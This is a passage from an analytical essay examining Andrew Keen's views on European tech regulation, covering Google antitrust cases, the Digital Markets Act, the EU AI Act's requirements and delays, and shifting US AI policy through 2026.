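Keen also counted competition law as a European success. In his 2019 essay, he praised the EU's "aggressive" investigation of Google, which had by then produced two fines. Show notes for a later episode of his programme disclose that he is married to a Google vice-president responsible for litigation. If anything, that gave him a reason to go easy on the company rather than praise the investigation.

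EU courts have mostly sided with the Commission on its fines against Google. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. In 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion for the conditions it imposed on makers of Android phones. The General Court largely agreed in 2022 but lowered the fine to €4.125 billion, and Google appealed again. In 2024 the General Court annulled a third fine, of €1.49 billion. In September 2025 the Commission imposed a fourth fine, of €2.95 billion, for favouring Google's own advertising technology.

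These cases were slow. The final judgment in the shopping case came almost fourteen years after the Commission opened its investigation in 2010, which is longer than a start-up with a better shopping service could have waited.

The Digital Markets Act is the EU's attempt to move faster. The Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers" and gives them a list of rules, rather than proving abuse case by case. The rules have applied since March 2024. For instance, gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of rivals. In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first fines under the Act, €500 million on Apple for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and €200 million on Meta for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

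Google handled about nine in ten European searches in 2025, much as it had in 2018. This gives little support to the idea that Europe had found an effective way to open the search market. It doesn't prove that the law failed, since Google's share might have grown without intervention, and the shopping case wasn't about that market.

### Companies that can compete

Keen anticipated part of this problem when he told Mahajan that Europe in particular needed "companies that can compete with these large American companies". In a 2021 interview with Project Syndicate, Vestager acknowledged that European firms had lacked both a single digital market and the capital market they needed to grow. She hoped they would do better in industrial uses of digital technology, such as health, energy and transport. Antitrust fines can't provide these firms with investors, and if GDPR discouraged new apps, it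 made the shortage of challengers slightly worse.

One of the challengers in Keen's book was Cliqz, a German company that built a private search engine and browser. According to DataEthics, its chief executive told Keen that Silicon Valley was unprepared for the future because consumers did not want to be tracked. Cliqz closed both products in 2020, two years after GDPR took effect. WhoTracks.me, a project Cliqz had helped create, continued after they closed and supplied the data that Miller and colleagues used to measure GDPR's effects.

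## Keen on AI law in Europe and the United States

The EU had no AI law when Keen praised its regulators in 2018 and 2019. It has since passed the EU AI Act, and AI has become a regular subject of his show, but the notes and transcripts of some twenty episodes on AI, regulation and Europe contain no opinion from Keen on the Act or on any bill in Congress. The show has run to almost 3,000 episodes, so he may have given one elsewhere.

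Keen's statements need careful handling because he mostly asks the questions, and a question meant to provoke a guest isn't a statement of belief. The written notes often summarise the guest's views, and in February 2025 Keen said he was using AI "more and more" to summarise the conversations. The transcripts also contain errors, such as "DeepSea" for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In June 2026, while Keen was in Europe, his regular guest Keith Teare ran an episode with a bot imitating Keen, who thought it more interesting than the original. The safest evidence is what Keen writes in the first person or says in a full transcript.

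### The argument over Vance's speech

In February 2025 US Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Keen (2025) discussed the speech on 15 February with Teare, a British entrepreneur in Palo Alto who co-founded TechCrunch and publishes the newsletter That Was The Week.

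Teare called the speech "a breath of fresh air". He argued that Europeans assume AI is dangerous, so they make new products pass through layers of regulation. As a result, he said, most American AI developments never launch in Europe, and the European economy suffers. On Keen's show in August 2024, he had argued more broadly that regulation had killed European innovation and that America was not far behind.

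Keen mostly questioned Vance's motives. He asked why an "America First" politician would want Europe to develop strong AI companies. Teare conceded that Vance probably didn't expect any to emerge, and described the speech as "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech", meant to open Europe to American products. Keen wondered whether Europe might turn to Chinese AI companies instead. When Teare said that the spirit of the age now favoured technology, Keen replied that it always had in Palo Alto, and that universities and book publishers thought the opposite.

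However, Keen didn't challenge the central claim or ask which products were missing from Europe and which rules had kept them out. Neither man mentioned the AI Act by name. When Teare said that income per head was as low as $35,000 in Europe and $85,000 in America, Keen called it "an astonishing shift". The EU figure for 2024 was closer to $43,000, and because prices are lower in Europe, the gap in living standards is smaller than the gap in income. Teare also said that Europe had been falling behind for a decade. The AI Act can't have caused that, because its first obligations had applied for only thirteen days when they spoke.

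Keen also seemed to confuse regulation with regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. He asked whether "the period of regulatory capture" was over and cited Lina Khan, who had been one of the technology giants' toughest opponents as head of the Federal Trade Commission. The mistake matters because Vance's best argument was his warning that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves, and Keen, who favours regulation, needs an answer to it.

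Keen then linked the speech to the EU's decision to drop its AI liability directive, a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted the work programme that withdrew the proposal, so the speech can hardly have caused the decision. Teare told Keen not to give the speech too much credit.

Keen stated his own view more clearly in a later episode about EU rules for Apple, probably from March 2025. Teare predicted that aggressive regulation would make Europe irrelevant. Keen wrote in the notes, "But I'm not so sure." He doubted that Europe would ever produce a company with Google's global power, but he expected it to have technology companies able to compete with American and Chinese ones in the long run, because Europe was becoming militarily independent of Washington and technological independence would eventually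 follow. This is more a hope for political autonomy than an argument for regulation, and governments could pursue that autonomy through subsidies or defence contracts without passing any AI law.

### Guests who want stronger law

Other guests have argued the opposite case to Keen. In autumn 2024 he interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, about *Taming Silicon Valley*, in which Marcus argues that AI must work for the public rather than for a few billionaires. Keen introduced him as unusually "outspoken or prescient". In a later episode Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas, would arrive by 2100, though not in 2027 and perhaps not by 2050. Keen wrote that this "only underlines" the need to regulate AI before it regulates us.

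A distant date for general intelligence does not obviously make regulation more urgent. Marcus's case is better without the forecast, because his book is mainly about harms from existing systems, such as disinformation and the use of people's work without permission. Those harms would justify a law even if general intelligence never came.

In the same week as the first Marcus interview, Keen spoke to Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament and the author of *The Tech Coup*. Schaake argues that Silicon Valley companies have used talk of innovation to resist regulation and have begun to take over powers that belong to governments. In Keen's summary, she therefore wants not only new rules but a "radical reinvention" of political institutions, to give them the agility and intelligence to deal with these companies. Her argument fills a gap in Keen's account of his five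 tools, which includes regulation but barely addresses whether the state is competent to carry it out.

Keen introduces both guests warmly, but he does the same for most authors, and he gives Teare far more airtime than either guest. He came closer to taking a position himself in mid-2025, in a conversation with Jason Pack, host of the podcast *Disorder*. Pack wanted a "NATO for AI", a treaty among democracies to coordinate control of AI, data storage and energy. According to Keen's show notes, both men suggested that only a major catastrophe would make people recognise the need for government. This fits what Keen said in 2018 about needing a good crisis. But the page for the same conversation on Pack's podcast, *Can Big Global Government Actually Regulate AI?*, gives only Pack's views.

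### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including manipulation that causes serious harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour and leads to unjustified penalties. The points scheme in Suining County, which Keen used as his example of Big Brother, would probably be illegal in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

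A second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For most listed uses, providers assess their own compliance. Below that tier, the rules mainly require disclosure. Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose it. The Act imposes no special duties for spam filters and most other software.

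Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. They don't need a licence to release a model, but the Commission can order it off the market.

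| Part of the Act | Original start date | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | One ban added in the 2026 deal |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | Proposed delay to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Proposed delay to August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter of the investment firm a16z (2026), negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 and aimed to adopt it before 2 August, when the first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. The deal also set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for the added ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

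Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Until the standard exists, the company has to work out for itself what terms like "appropriate" accuracy mean, and small firms are less able to afford lawyers for this.

### Does the Act hold back European AI?

Some of the best evidence that it does comes from European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the main duties for two years. European policy was supposed to help these firms. They had an interest in lighter rules, but the Commission's own proposal to delay the duties suggests that their complaint had substance.

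The timing counts against Teare's stronger claim that AI regulation explains Europe's weakness. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Act imposed no duties that year. Investors could anticipate it from 2021, so it may have discouraged some projects before it took effect. But Britain, which has no equivalent law, was also far behind, with $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against $109 billion in the United States.

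Some American products did reach Europe late. Apple postponed its AI features for iPhones in the EU in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act. Meta held back a model that year and complained about an unpredictable regulatory environment after a dispute over training on Europeans' data, which GDPR governs. Teare had a point about European digital law as a whole, and GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but this doesn't show that the AI Act was responsible for the delays.

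Two of Keen's guests from DLD, a technology conference in Munich, gave other explanations in early 2026. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told Keen that it was not yet "game over" for Europe against American and Chinese technology companies, but close. He proposed a true single market for services, so that a firm could sell across the continent without adapting to each country. John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times, acknowledged that European rules are complex and that capital for maturing companies is scarce, but he saw a resilient generation of founders building global firms. The Act evidently did not deter every investor, since Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began.

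No one can yet measure the effect of the high-risk rules, which are the most demanding part of the Act for ordinary businesses. There is a good case that the Act adds cost and uncertainty, but not that it caused Europe's lag, since most of the lag came before the Act.

### Which dangers worry Keen

In 2018 Keen worried about jobs, surveillance and the power of a few companies. He told Matthews that if computers ever acquired agency, "we'll be enslaved by them", but he didn't expect it for generations.

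Keen is less confident now. When Teare said in April 2026 that AI is not dangerous, Keen replied in the notes to *Just Say It Out Loud* that he was "certainly not so sure". The next month, in *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Keen had Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution challenge Teare with five worries, from unemployment to a conscious AI that kills everyone. But Keen is not a convinced pessimist either. When the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued on his show that fear of an AI apocalypse is a moral panic, he admitted that the analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

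According to Sogeti Labs' *Can 'Big Tech' Be Trusted to Design Our Agentic Future* (2026), Keen said in a 2025 keynote that he had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the odds that AI would destroy the world. Hinton reportedly answered 10 to 15 percent, then admitted that he had no idea how he knew. The exact wording may be unreliable, because Sogeti Labs made the write-up almost entirely with AI tools and it wrongly lists Larry Page of Google among the founders of OpenAI.

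Even in that speech, Keen seems to have worried more about people losing agency than about machines gaining it. He argued that "agentic AI", the industry's name for systems that carry out tasks on their own, takes control away from its users. He also predicted that when the AI boom collapses, the American government will rescue companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the resulting union of state and industry will be "surveillance fascism". He had feared monopoly and surveillance before, but now he expected the state to side with the companies.

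Work still matters to Keen too. In *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026), he said Teare's vision of a future in which nobody has to work sounded "incredibly boring". Keen is part of the move toward less human work himself, having told Teare in 2025 that thanks to AI he didn't need a large editorial staff.

### Who should make the rules in America

Keen's most direct remarks on American AI policy concern a company, Anthropic, rather than a law. In early 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of War use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Teare thought Amodei had blundered by trying to set government policy "through a sales contract". Keen was more sympathetic in *Is Anthropic Wrong?* (2026), where he saw the refusal as a political stand against Donald Trump at a time when Congress was marginal and corporations were increasingly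 powerful.

Keen went further two weeks later, in March, when Teare said that elected and appointed officials, not chief executives, should set AI policy. Keen wrote that he was "not so sure", because a country with a dysfunctional political system needs leaders like Amodei to take ethical stands. "If not, then who?" he asked. Weeks earlier, Keen had mocked Amodei as an adolescent who wanted to have his cake and eat it by warning of AI's dangers while building it.

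This is an odd position for Keen, whose books argue that citizens should shape technology through elected governments. Here Teare, who dislikes regulation, was defending the authority of those governments against a private company. Keen could reply that he always counted responsible business leaders among his five tools, but he also insisted that no tool works alone. An executive's conscience affects only the company that executive runs, and only while the executive has the job.

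### Has America caught up?

Keen told Mahajan in 2019 that the Americans "generally do" lag behind but would catch up. He gave no date and didn't define catching up, so the forecast is hard to refute. For most of 2025 the United States was moving away from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

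An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or a federal law that overrides it, which is called preemption, and in the order Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill to do this. The order was therefore aimed mainly at the states, where America had been catching up with Europe. In September 2025, California had passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as the AI Act does.

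In 2026 the administration changed course without passing a law. Platformer reports that a powerful new model made officials reconsider their scorn for AI safety. Keen said in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* that by late June the Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic they needed approval for which customers could buy their most advanced models. He described this as "supposedly" voluntary, "for now, at least". Teare thought the companies had raised false alarms about their own technology to win protection from competitors, and that this had now backfired.

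*Government control of AI has begun*, an article in Transformer, an AI policy news site, criticises such decisions as "guided entirely by vibes", because Congress has set no clear rules for them. It adds that Trump's supporters may regret this much discretion if Democrats win in 2028.

The dispute over a permanent regulator became public in August. David Sacks, a leading voice on AI policy in Trump's camp, derided the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks warned of long waits for approval and a handicap against China. Keen's favourite precedent, the 1966 road safety law, partly answers him by showing that a safety regulator doesn't have to approve every product in advance. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order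 a recall if they get it wrong. However, a dangerous AI model is harder to recall once people have copied it.

Congress has still passed nothing comparable to the AI Act. The gap has narrowed partly because Europe has sought to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. American officials now have a say in who may buy the most powerful models, but they decide case by case. Keen admired Europe for binding companies by enforceable law, and by that standard America had not caught up seven years after he said it would.
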